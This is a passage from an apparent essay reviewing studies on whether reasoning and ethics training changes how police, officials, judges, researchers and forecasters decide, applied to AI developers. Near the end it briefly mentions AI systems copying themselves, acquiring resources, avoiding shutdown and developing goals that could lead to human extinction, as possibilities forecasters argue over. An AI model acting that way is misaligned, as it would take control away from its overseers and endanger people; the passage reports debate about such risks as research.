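Officers could reduce their use of force by avoiding difficult situations, but the trained officers don't seem to have done this. They were about as active as the others in traffic stops, gun recoveries and other work. Dube and colleagues also tested officers in the simulator about four months after the course. Trained officers were more likely to fire at people who posed a deadly threat, and no more likely to fire at people who did not. They had spent more time in the simulator, though, so practice with it may explain part of the difference. The simulator tested situations where holding back was a mistake, which the racing case in the HEC Paris study did not.

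In another test, officers looked at photographs of ambiguous scenes and chose between an innocent explanation and a criminal one. Trained officers remembered more details that contradicted their conclusion than untrained officers did, and just as many that supported it. They also decided faster, although Dube and colleagues had expected them to take longer. This result is useful for AI developers, who might resist a course they thought would slow every decision.

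Although the course had barely mentioned race, trained officers also made 11% fewer arrests of Black people, with no significant change in their arrests of others. Many police departments run courses specifically about implicit racial bias, but these appear to be ineffective, according to Dube and colleagues. Teaching officers to look for another explanation may have worked better than telling them which bias to avoid. Less experienced officers improved more, which is less encouraging for a company whose most senior people make the final launch decisions.

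The effects weakened with time, though Dube and colleagues could not say exactly when. Over the full year after training, uses of force were 12% lower and discretionary arrests 18% lower. If officers used force about equally often throughout the year, the reduction in force over the last eight months would have been only about 6% or 7%. The reduction in injuries had clearly begun to fade by the fifth month. Dube and colleagues conclude that officers would need refresher training.

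Short reminders at work may help too. Dube and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Owens and others in which supervisors asked police officers to talk through how they had handled recent situations. The officers made fewer arrests over the next six weeks. The supervisors also modelled respectful treatment of people, so reflection may not fully explain the drop.

### Officials who learned what counts as good evidence

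*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) describes an experiment in teaching officials to distinguish cause from correlation. About 200 recruits to Pakistan's senior civil service, whom the researchers call deputy ministers, took part. Each received, by lottery, either an introduction to the statistics of cause and effect or a self-help book. They wrote two 1,500-word essays, one summarising the book and one on how they would apply it in their jobs. A few months later they attended an online session of presentations, a lecture by one of the book's authors, and a discussion, each lasting half an hour. The work counted towards their final results at the training academy.

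Six months after receiving the books, the recruits had to choose between treating schoolchildren for worms and building computer labs in schools, a choice that officials of similar rank also faced at the time. The instructions nudged the recruits towards computers. They then read a summary of a randomised trial, in which children who had been treated for worms earned 13% more per hour up to 20 years later, and chose again. The share who chose deworming rose from 40% to 80% among the trained recruits but did not rise among the others.

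The trained recruits also changed their minds in a sensible pattern. Those who had expected deworming to have a smaller effect switched to it, and those who had expected a larger effect did not. Their scores in the academy's regular tests of research methods and public policy rose by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. These are good signs that they had learned the material, but the policy choice was an exercise that didn't affect any real schools.

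Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023), in conference slides with the same title, report a stronger result from the officials' work. A year after the training, trained officials recommended funding for policies backed by randomised trials twice as often as the others, and recommended three times as much money. The training did not affect their recommendations on policies for which they had received no such evidence. If this result is right, an inexpensive course changed real budgets, but the slides give few details of how the researchers measured the recommendations. A second trial, with 230 tax officers, would test whether trained officers sent more reminder letters and collected more tax. In January 2023 the researchers had collected the data but not yet analysed it.

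This kind of training could lead an AI developer to take the risks of her work either more or less seriously. The trained officials were willing to pay more for randomised trials and half as much for correlational studies. That is wise when a trial is possible, but no one can run a randomised trial of an AI catastrophe. A developer with the same preferences might demand evidence that does not exist and dismiss the warnings that are available. She might equally notice that her evidence for the system's safety is no better than the evidence behind those warnings.

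### Judges who took an economics course

The officials became keener on the kind of evidence their book recommended, and American judges changed in a similar way after a course in economics. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) studied the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which taught almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. The study compared judges' decisions before and after they attended, using published appeals court opinions and a million criminal sentences.

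The researchers did not assign judges to the course at random. But the course often had more applicants than places, attracted judges of all backgrounds and admitted them in the order they applied, so it is less likely that only judges who already favoured its ideas got in. A judge might still have applied when she was becoming more interested in economics, and would have changed somewhat without the course.

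After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher sentences. In an earlier version of the paper, Ash and colleagues also reported that the judges made more conservative decisions in economic cases and favoured weaker antitrust enforcement. These two results do not appear in the published article's abstract, as quoted in Econlib's *Ideas Have Consequences*.

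In a still earlier draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) estimated that judges who had taken the course gave sentences about 20%, or ten months, longer once the Supreme Court had allowed judges more discretion in *United States v. Booker*. That decision came in 2005, at least five years after the judges in the study had attended. The Chicago officers' habits had weakened within a year. Ideas from a course may therefore last longer than a technique that people have to remember to use under pressure, but this is only a guess because the two studies are so different.

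Longer sentences don't show that the judges were reasoning better. One of the ideas that spread through their opinions was "optimal deterrence", roughly that a penalty should be large enough to discourage the crime at an acceptable cost. A judge who had learned to think of a sentence as the price of a crime might reasonably raise it, while another who reasoned equally well might give more weight to rehabilitation. The study shows that a course can change serious decisions across a large part of a profession, but the decisions changed in line with what the course taught.

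The ideas also reached judges who had not attended. Federal appeals judges usually sit in panels of three, and judges who had sat with a trained colleague began using economic ideas in their own later opinions. In LPE Project's *As If the Last 30 Years Never Happened*, the researchers describe these as simplified versions of the ideas. A few trained people might spread ideas through an AI company in the same way, as Salamon hoped when she proposed her workshop for AI students.

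Suppose a company's engineers take a reasoning course that uses AI catastrophe as its main example, and they later delay more launches. They might be estimating risks more accurately, or they might have absorbed the teacher's view of AI, as the judges seem to have absorbed their teachers' view of the law. To find out which, researchers could teach the same techniques to another group of engineers using examples from medicine or engineering, and see whether they also delay more launches.

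### Medical students and intelligence analysts who did no better

Medicine and intelligence analysis have both taken cognitive bias seriously, but the results of training in reasoning there are much less encouraging. The two main sets of studies tested trainees on realistic problems with known answers instead of following people on the job. This is an easier test, so anyone who fails to improve on it is unlikely to improve at work.

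In *Ineffectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Reduce Biases in Diagnostic Reasoning* (2014), Sherbino and colleagues taught cognitive forcing strategies to senior medical students working in emergency medicine. These strategies are rules that make a doctor stop and check for a particular kind of mistake. For example, doctors often stop looking once they have found one thing wrong, so a student might learn to always search an X-ray for a second injury after finding the first. On computer-based cases, students who had learned the strategies made about as many diagnostic errors as those who had not.

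One possible reason is that a second look helps only if the doctor can recognise what she is looking for. A student who does not know what a subtle fracture looks like will miss it the second time too. The same would apply to an AI engineer who asks herself "what else could I be missing?" about a system she does not understand well. The Chicago officers, by contrast, had at least two years on the job and could already imagine several reasons why a teenager might run away from them.

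Intelligence agencies have long encouraged analysts to use structured techniques, which lay out a problem in fixed steps. The best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, is meant to counter confirmation bias. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most in its favour.

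In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use this technique or not on a problem with a correct probability. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps. Evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the technique may have made some judgements less consistent and less accurate. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who had recently learned the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not, although they were better at judging which information was useful.

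A simple version of the technique can give the wrong answer even if an analyst follows it perfectly. Suppose three weak clues count against the first explanation, and each is 1.2 times as likely if the second is true. One strong clue counts against the second explanation, and it is ten times as likely if the first is true. An analyst who counts the clues against each explanation will prefer the second, by three to one. But if the clues are independent, the weak ones together favour the second by only about 1.7 to 1, so the evidence as a whole favours the first by almost 6 to 1. A safety review that counts the concerns for and against a launch could make the same mistake.

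Mandel and colleagues cut the average error by more than half by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging the estimates of several analysts. Neither step required training the analysts. In the forecasting tournaments, too, combining people's efforts improved accuracy more than training them did.

### Why some lessons reached the job

The studies differed in their participants, their courses and the outcomes they measured, so it is not certain which differences mattered. Still, comparing them rules out some simple explanations.

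| People trained | What they practised on | Who wanted the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Their own ventures | The founders themselves | More dropped their projects |
| Chicago police | Simulated patrol situations | The police department | Less force and fewer arrests, fading over a year |
| Pakistani officials | Essays about their own work | The training academy | Different choices in an exercise, perhaps also in office |
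| US judges | Economics | The course's organisers | Different rulings, not known to be better |
| Medical students | Diagnosis | Their teachers | No fewer errors |
| Intelligence analysts | A standard method of their profession | Intelligence agencies | No gain in accuracy |

Training closely matched to the job isn't enough to change how professionals work. The medical students learned rules written for the kind of case they would see, and the analysts used a method their profession recommends. An employer's approval isn't enough either. Intelligence agencies wanted their analysts to use the technique, but the trained analysts still skipped steps.

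Practice on realistic cases seems to help if someone discusses the learner's choices with her afterwards. The founders worked on their own companies and got comments from instructors and other founders. The Chicago department provided four trainers for every 16 officers, and the trainers spent much of their time going over what each officer had noticed and missed. The officers could also use each lesson on patrol before the next one. This fits the earlier finding that a game with personal feedback reduced bias more than a video did.

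The professionals also got feedback from their work at different speeds. A founder could learn within weeks whether customers wanted the product, and an officer often learned within minutes whether the shiny object was a phone. Judges rarely find out whether a longer sentence prevented a crime, yet they changed their decisions too. People apparently don't need feedback to adopt new ideas, but without it no one can tell whether those ideas improve their judgement.

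The pattern may instead reflect how the studies measured results. The medical students and analysts faced problems with known answers, so the researchers could check whether they had become more accurate. Most of the successful studies recorded changes in behaviour that were probably improvements but could not be checked in this way. If researchers could find out which abandoned ventures would have succeeded, or which arrests were justified, some of those successes might look weaker. The Chicago simulator test is the best evidence against this explanation, because officers fired more often when the threat was real, which they would not have done if they had simply become hesitant.

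### Conditions in an AI company

An AI company could provide realistic practice fairly easily, using its records of past launches, failed tests and near misses. It could give engineers the information a team had at the time, without the outcome, and ask them to decide whether to launch. They would then discuss the clues they had used and missed. The company should include launches that went well, so that engineers could not do well by always choosing to delay. It could also base the lessons on its engineers' own work. CFAR's AI workshops let participants practise on their personal lives if they preferred, which is further from what they do on the job.

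Engineers would get quick feedback on ordinary failures, such as an attack that gets past a safeguard in testing, but none on catastrophes. A company could therefore expect the training to work best on ordinary failures, and would have to hope that better habits carried over to catastrophes.

The employer's interests are a bigger obstacle. Dube and colleagues estimated that the Chicago course cost $807 to $864 per officer and saved $1,062 per officer in injuries alone, before counting any benefit to the public, so the department had its own good reasons to want less force. An AI company has similar reasons to want fewer failures that lead to refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. But a company that counts only its own losses, as in the invented release decision, may prefer to launch when a delay would be better for the company and the public combined. It might pay for a course that helped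 engineers find bugs, but not for one that led them to ask for three more months before a release.

Launches are also rare, and many people share the decision. The officers and founders used their training on choices they could make themselves. A developer's closest equivalents are smaller decisions about whether to investigate a strange test result, whether to report it, and which failures to test for. The evidence suggests that training is more likely to change these decisions than to stop a launch.

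A company could check this by training a randomly chosen half of its engineers first and counting how many in each half reported an unexplained test result over the next few months. By the earlier formula, about 400 engineers would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. Reviewers who did not know who had taken the course could then judge how many of the reports described real problems, which would show whether the trained engineers found more real problems or only raised more false alarms.

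## Does ethics training make engineers and scientists reconsider their projects?

In the third of the five steps, a developer questions her own project as critically as she would someone else's. Ethics teachers have tried for decades to make engineers and scientists examine their own work. Like rationality trainers, they want the developer to consider changing her project, but they teach her to ask who could be harmed and what she owes them rather than how likely the harm is. In the invented release decision, ethics training would mainly affect whose losses the team counts.

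### Eleven dilemmas and a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted a code of ethics for computing in 1972 and says it should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code affects such decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code. All participants then considered 11 situations, most drawn from dilemmas programmers had described online, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

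The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that cut their pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the professionals who saw the code, 21 out of 49 (43%) said they would build software to evade a test, compared with 21 out of 56 (38%) of those who did not see it. With so few people, the code's effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 13-percentage-point decrease to a 24-point increase.

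The test also used a weak form of training. Participants read a document once, and the comparison group was also told that ethics mattered to the company. But 100 of the 105 professionals already thought ethical behaviour was important for success in an organisation, and 42 would still have built the cheating software. Telling such people that ethics matters seems unlikely to change much.

Knowing about the scandal may have helped more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have built the software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow such news may have been more careful anyway, and the situation was so close to the real case that they only had to recognise it. An AI developer can learn in the same way from a famous failure that resembles her project, but the worst risks of AI have no such precedent.

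The answers also show only what people say they would do. McNamara and colleagues had first tried asking software engineering researchers about ethical decisions from their own work, but concluded that people might not remember such decisions or might not want to discuss them face to face. This is an obstacle for any course that asks developers to examine their own projects in front of an instructor.

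### Courses for students and researchers

Computer science degrees have little room for a full ethics course, so some universities add short ethics sessions to their technical courses. Harvard's pilot programme surveyed students after each session. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that more than 80% of students in every course found the session interesting, and in all but two classes more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. Northeastern University has run similar sessions since 2019. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) tested how Northeastern's sessions affected attitudes that the teachers consider central to designing technology ethically.

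Interest and attitudes may make students more willing to examine their own work, but neither evaluation measured whether they did. A teacher could test this by giving students a design task in a different course some weeks later, without mentioning ethics, and counting how many raised a possible harm. The unannounced racing case at HEC Paris tested debiasing in a similar way.

Ethics training for working scientists is usually called "responsible conduct of research" and covers topics such as honest reporting, credit for authors and the treatment of human subjects. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 evaluations of such programmes, and *Effective strategies for research integrity training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues) later reviewed training reported between 1990 and early 2020. Most studies find that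 ethics training has modest effects at best, according to *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online*, although recent reviews suggest that it is improving.

An improvement can mean that participants know the rules better, reason better about invented cases, or behave differently in their own research. Only a change in behavior would count as completing the third step. In *Modeling the Instructional Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Education*, Watts, Mulhearn and colleagues used data from 235 courses to build a model that predicts how well a course will teach. Such a model can help a university choose a better course, but a scientist can learn the material thoroughly and still carry on with the same experiment.

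*Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes an attempt to discourage practices that fall short of fraud, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. The results did not support the main hypothesis, and if anything the intervention tended to make researchers rationalise such practices. In some earlier studies, trainees finished overconfident about their ability to handle ethical problems. Developers who are sure they would notice an ethical problem have less reason to look for one.

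Training in research conduct teaches scientists to carry out and report a study properly. Even perfect training of this kind would leave out most of what worries people about AI, because a team could get consent from every participant, share its data and report its results honestly while building a system that nobody should release.

### A social scientist in the laboratory

Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) sends a social scientist or philosopher into the laboratory to question researchers while they are making decisions, so it doesn't rely on them remembering a course. Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, developed the approach during three years in an engineering laboratory. He called it midstream modulation because the visitor tries to adjust, or modulate, a project after it has received funding and before regulators see its results.

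In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) explains the protocol and how he used it. The visitor watches experiments, attends laboratory meetings and regularly meets each researcher to discuss a current decision. Together they identify the opportunity the researcher sees, the considerations that matter to her, her alternatives, and the outcome. The visitor also diagrams how her decisions have led to one another. She corrects the diagram, and they discuss the new version at their next meeting.

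In Fisher's pilot study, a researcher used the protocol while trying to grow tiny tubes inside a fibre:

| Part of the decision | What the researcher said or did |
|---|---|
| Opportunity | Wondered whether the tubes would grow in a fibre |
| Considerations | Thought about the fibre's size and properties and the procedure, without knowing of any application |
| Alternatives | Could think only of ferrocene, an iron compound, as the catalyst, then suggested a ferrofluid, a liquid containing magnetic particles |
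| Outcome | Failed with ferrocene, which was also messy, and got promising results with the ferrofluid |

The researcher adopted the alternative catalyst and changed a disposal method, both of which were relevant to health and the environment. The project's description, *sociotechnical integration research*, divides this kind of change into three stages. First, social and ethical considerations influence a decision without anyone remarking on them. Then the researcher recognises them, and finally she deliberately takes them into account.

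This is a real change to an experiment, which none of the courses above demonstrated. But ferrocene had failed, so the researcher had a technical reason to switch as well as a safety reason. The case does not show that anyone would give up a working experiment. Some people in the laboratory had at first resisted the exercise, saying that such questions were not their job or that others would decide.

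Schuurbiers worked with four PhD students in molecular biology, two at Delft University of Technology and two at Arizona State University, spending 12 weeks at each university. He interviewed four other students only at the beginning and end. Several students wore two gloves on a hand to protect themselves from a toxic chemical, then opened cupboards without taking off the outer one. When he pointed this out at a laboratory meeting, people argued about safety rules that nobody seemed to follow, and within days several people had started wearing lab coats again.

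One of them had been meaning to wear his lab coat for some time but expected people to find it odd. He put it on after noticing a colleague in one, because he would no longer be the only one. Like the people in the smoke-filled room, he had been taking his cue from others. A course that trained him alone might not have given him the courage to go first.

The conversations about wider consequences changed opinions more than they changed experiments. One student had chosen to insert a mouse gene rather than a human gene into a micro-organism. He had discussed only technical reasons with his supervisors, but he told Schuurbiers that he was also uneasy about putting "a piece of human" into a microbe. He had thought the ethics of building cells from scratch irrelevant because doing so might take another 20 years. Schuurbiers replied that 20 years earlier, few people would have predicted that laboratories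 would routinely order synthetic genes. The student then started to consider how others might misuse the technology, and said it would need extra regulation.

AI developers might dismiss a distant risk for the same reason. One well-chosen comparison seems to have made this student take such a risk seriously, but his project stayed the same. Schuurbiers writes that these wider discussions were valuable mainly because the students reflected critically on their research, and less because of any directly observable change in what they did.

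Schuurbiers asked the questions, observed the effects and wrote the account, so nobody independent checked his interpretation. He had four comparison students but did not observe their work in the same way, so comparing the groups can't establish whether his visits changed laboratory practice. One of the students he followed found an error in his own calculations, and credited this partly to his conversations with Schuurbiers and partly to preparing a talk for a work meeting. The method also takes a lot of time. At 8 to 12 hours a week, Schuurbiers spent about 100 to 140 hours in the laboratories at each university to follow two students. The forecasting volunteers, by contrast, improved after less than an hour of training.

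### Impact statements and ethics flags

Conferences and funders can instead require all researchers to consider the consequences of their work. Grant applications have long asked about "impact". But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that funders tend to ask about public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, both good and bad. It later replaced the statement with a checklist and added ethics guidelines. In 2021 its organisers accepted several papers subject to ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds.

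Authors write impact statements after finishing their experiments, so the statements can inform readers but can hardly change the studies they describe. A statement might influence its author's next project, but this is hard to tell from the statements themselves, because an author can describe a harm at length without doing anything about it.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, looked for changes in the research. They studied ICLR, another leading AI conference, because it publishes rejected papers and their reviews as well as accepted ones. Its reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern, such as a privacy risk or a harmful application. Between 2022 and 2026 they flagged 2,498 submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later versions of these papers and confirmed 446 by reading each pair.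 They then compared the parts of the two versions that the reviewer had objected to:

| Change after the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Methods, such as the data, model or tests | 5 | 1% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |

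17% of the papers showed a change in the research. Some authors removed details that could identify people, and others added safety tests or obtained approval from an ethics board. The review may not have caused even these changes, because a project can develop between versions for other reasons.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left these out of the next version, which usually went to different reviewers. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethics concern. Three authors agreed to be interviewed, and none described the ethics flag as a reason to redirect the research. One called review an "editorial process" and accepted some criticisms as fair, but saw the main one as a problem of presentation. That author's team cut the disputed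 part, rewrote the introduction and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling.

Some of the 83% who made no changes may have been right to leave their methods alone, because Nishi and colleagues did not judge whether each flag was justified. They also could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. There could be many, since the researchers found later versions of only about a quarter of the flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn. If 5% of the 1,857 teams had given up for ethical reasons, that would add 93 projects and raise the share that changed or stopped from 17% to 31%. The founders who learned to test their business ideas responded mainly by giving up more often, a response this study would miss.

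### A review before the money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers to address the consequences of their work before they begin it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed and ran the review, describe its first year in *ESR* (2021). Researchers who want a grant from a large AI programme at the university must write a statement, usually a page or more, about the risks of their project to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also state a principle for reducing each risk and explain how their design follows it. At least two academics from different fields read the statement. If they have serious concerns, the researchers must respond before the programme releases the money.

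The requirement to explain the design came from early versions, in which researchers would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. This may have been motivated reasoning or an honest estimate, but either way, they didn't change the project. Asking what they would do about the risk made it harder for them to stop after arguing that it was unlikely.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, whose data the team would use, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the tutors assuming a teacher would always be in the room, to test them with diverse groups of students, and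 to consult experts on fairness in education.

Other teams made weaker commitments. One was developing a sensor to detect stress at work and recognised that employers and governments could use it for surveillance. After discussions with the panel, the team committed to explaining the design's privacy protections in every paper it published. That might influence other engineers, but it would not stop a company from building a version without the protections.

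Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. But when 16 of them were interviewed, only four could name a specific change they had made, including one engineer who was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five reported no change. The last said it was too late to act on the panel's concerns because they were about data the project had already collected.

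The evaluation had no comparison group, and a few participants had applied to the programme partly because of the review, so it is unclear how many projects would have changed anyway. A third of the lead researchers did not answer the survey. The results are the researchers' own reports, so they can't be compared directly with the 17% at ICLR, where outsiders judged the changes from the papers.

The statements contain better evidence on whether people can see the risks in their own work. All 35 teams with small projects had to list their project's risks, and the panel raised at least one new risk for 26 of them. Some of these may have been minor, since reviewers asked for comments usually find something to add. Still, researchers who were trying to impress a funder overlooked possible harms that colleagues from other fields noticed. An AI developer who sincerely questions her project may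 overlook harms in the same way, and more training in reasoning would not give her a sociologist's or a doctor's knowledge.

The prospect of a review also made people think harder before anyone else read their statement. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses of its own technology because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. The team evidently could already do this exercise, which is very close to a premortem, and the review requirement gave it a reason to.

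Research teams might drop their commitments once they receive a grant, just as the ICLR authors often dropped their concessions once the original reviewers could no longer affect the result. Stanford planned to check each project's commitments in its annual grant report, but Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the review too early to say whether the researchers had kept them. Nishi and colleagues propose a similar check for conferences, in which authors who resubmit a paper would have to confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern.

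Some of the Stanford researchers wanted the kind of help that rationality training offers. One medical researcher complained that the panel raised ethical issues without helping the team work out how big they were, or whether the project's benefits outweighed them. A course in estimating probabilities and comparing losses could help with that, and researchers could use it immediately in writing about their own project. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a similar review to hiring decisions. An AI company could hold one when it allocates computing power for a large training run, while the team can still change its data, its safety tests or the system's purpose.

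## Do people who reason more carefully become more worried about AI?

A developer who questions her own project honestly may still decide that it is safe enough. The people who first proposed rationality training for AI developers generally expected better reasoning to make developers more worried. One way to check this is to ask people who already have the skills a course would teach, such as the best forecasters. If careful reasoning leads to worry about AI, they should be unusually worried.

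### What skilled forecasters concluded

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters were less worried about AI than AI experts were. From June to October, 80 superforecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, and 89 experts estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, their figures were 12% and about 2%.

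Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side had materially changed the other's mind after four months of discussion, even though the institute gave participants an incentive to share their best arguments. People who weigh evidence impartially should usually move closer as they share it, because each learns what the other knows. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This counts against their judgement, but a complacent superforecaster's mistakes about the distant future could also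 go uncorrected for lack of feedback.

The writer Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. Many participants might never have heard the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before, and a few months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions might not have been enough to absorb them. In that case, the superforecasters could have reasoned well from too little information.

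### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report recruiting 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were seriously concerned that it would. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

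The sceptics began by reading a long series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

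| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small movement owed little to the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited something like a new argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (One more corrected a typing error.)

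Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they did not understand each other. Participants could summarise the opposing arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. The institute had chosen people with strong and opposite views, so undecided engineers might have changed their minds more. But people chosen for extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, which should have brought the two groups' answers a little closer even if nobody had learned anything.

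Researchers in other fields also tend to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had joined adversarial collaborations and were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and for 41% the answer was complicated. The paper also reports that scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more detailed picture of when it held.

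### What the two groups still disagreed about

The sceptics and the concerned participants both expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. They disagreed about what would follow: how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned participants.

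The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Severe harm included a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction.

The two groups based these estimates on different comparisons. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so sudden extinction is unlikely. The concerned group started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Both groups took an outside view, meaning that they began with similar past cases. A course that teaches this method does not teach people whether AI is more like earlier technologies or more like a new species.

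The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting, but would change their minds if someone demonstrated a dangerous ability in a real system. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Participants in both groups would also learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that a developer who took a course alone would still be influenced by her colleagues' views.

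Some of the gap may come from the definition. Commenting on Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues' *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. But when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

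Many of the sceptics nevertheless thought their own low estimates were alarmingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If an existential catastrophe killed all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, a 0.12% chance of one would mean an average loss of nearly 10 million lives. A developer who accepted that estimate would have good reason to spend a great deal on safety. Training that left her estimate unchanged could still affect her plans if it taught her to multiply a small probability by a large loss.

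### How the forecasts have fared

Since 2022 AI has progressed faster than either group in the tournament expected, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three AI benchmarks, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025:

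| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four events were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and each alone favours the experts' forecasts by a factor of only two to four.

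The experts also overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect faster change than superforecasters do, and that expectation proved more accurate for AI than for climate technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

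The best evidence on whether good judgement goes with worry comes from comparing participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy is so far a poor guide to whose long-term estimates to trust. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a weak link, and every participant was a capable forecaster or a specialist, so the result does not rule out a difference between good forecasters and poor ones. But it gives a trainer no reason to expect that students who become more accurate will become more worried.

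### How worried AI researchers already are

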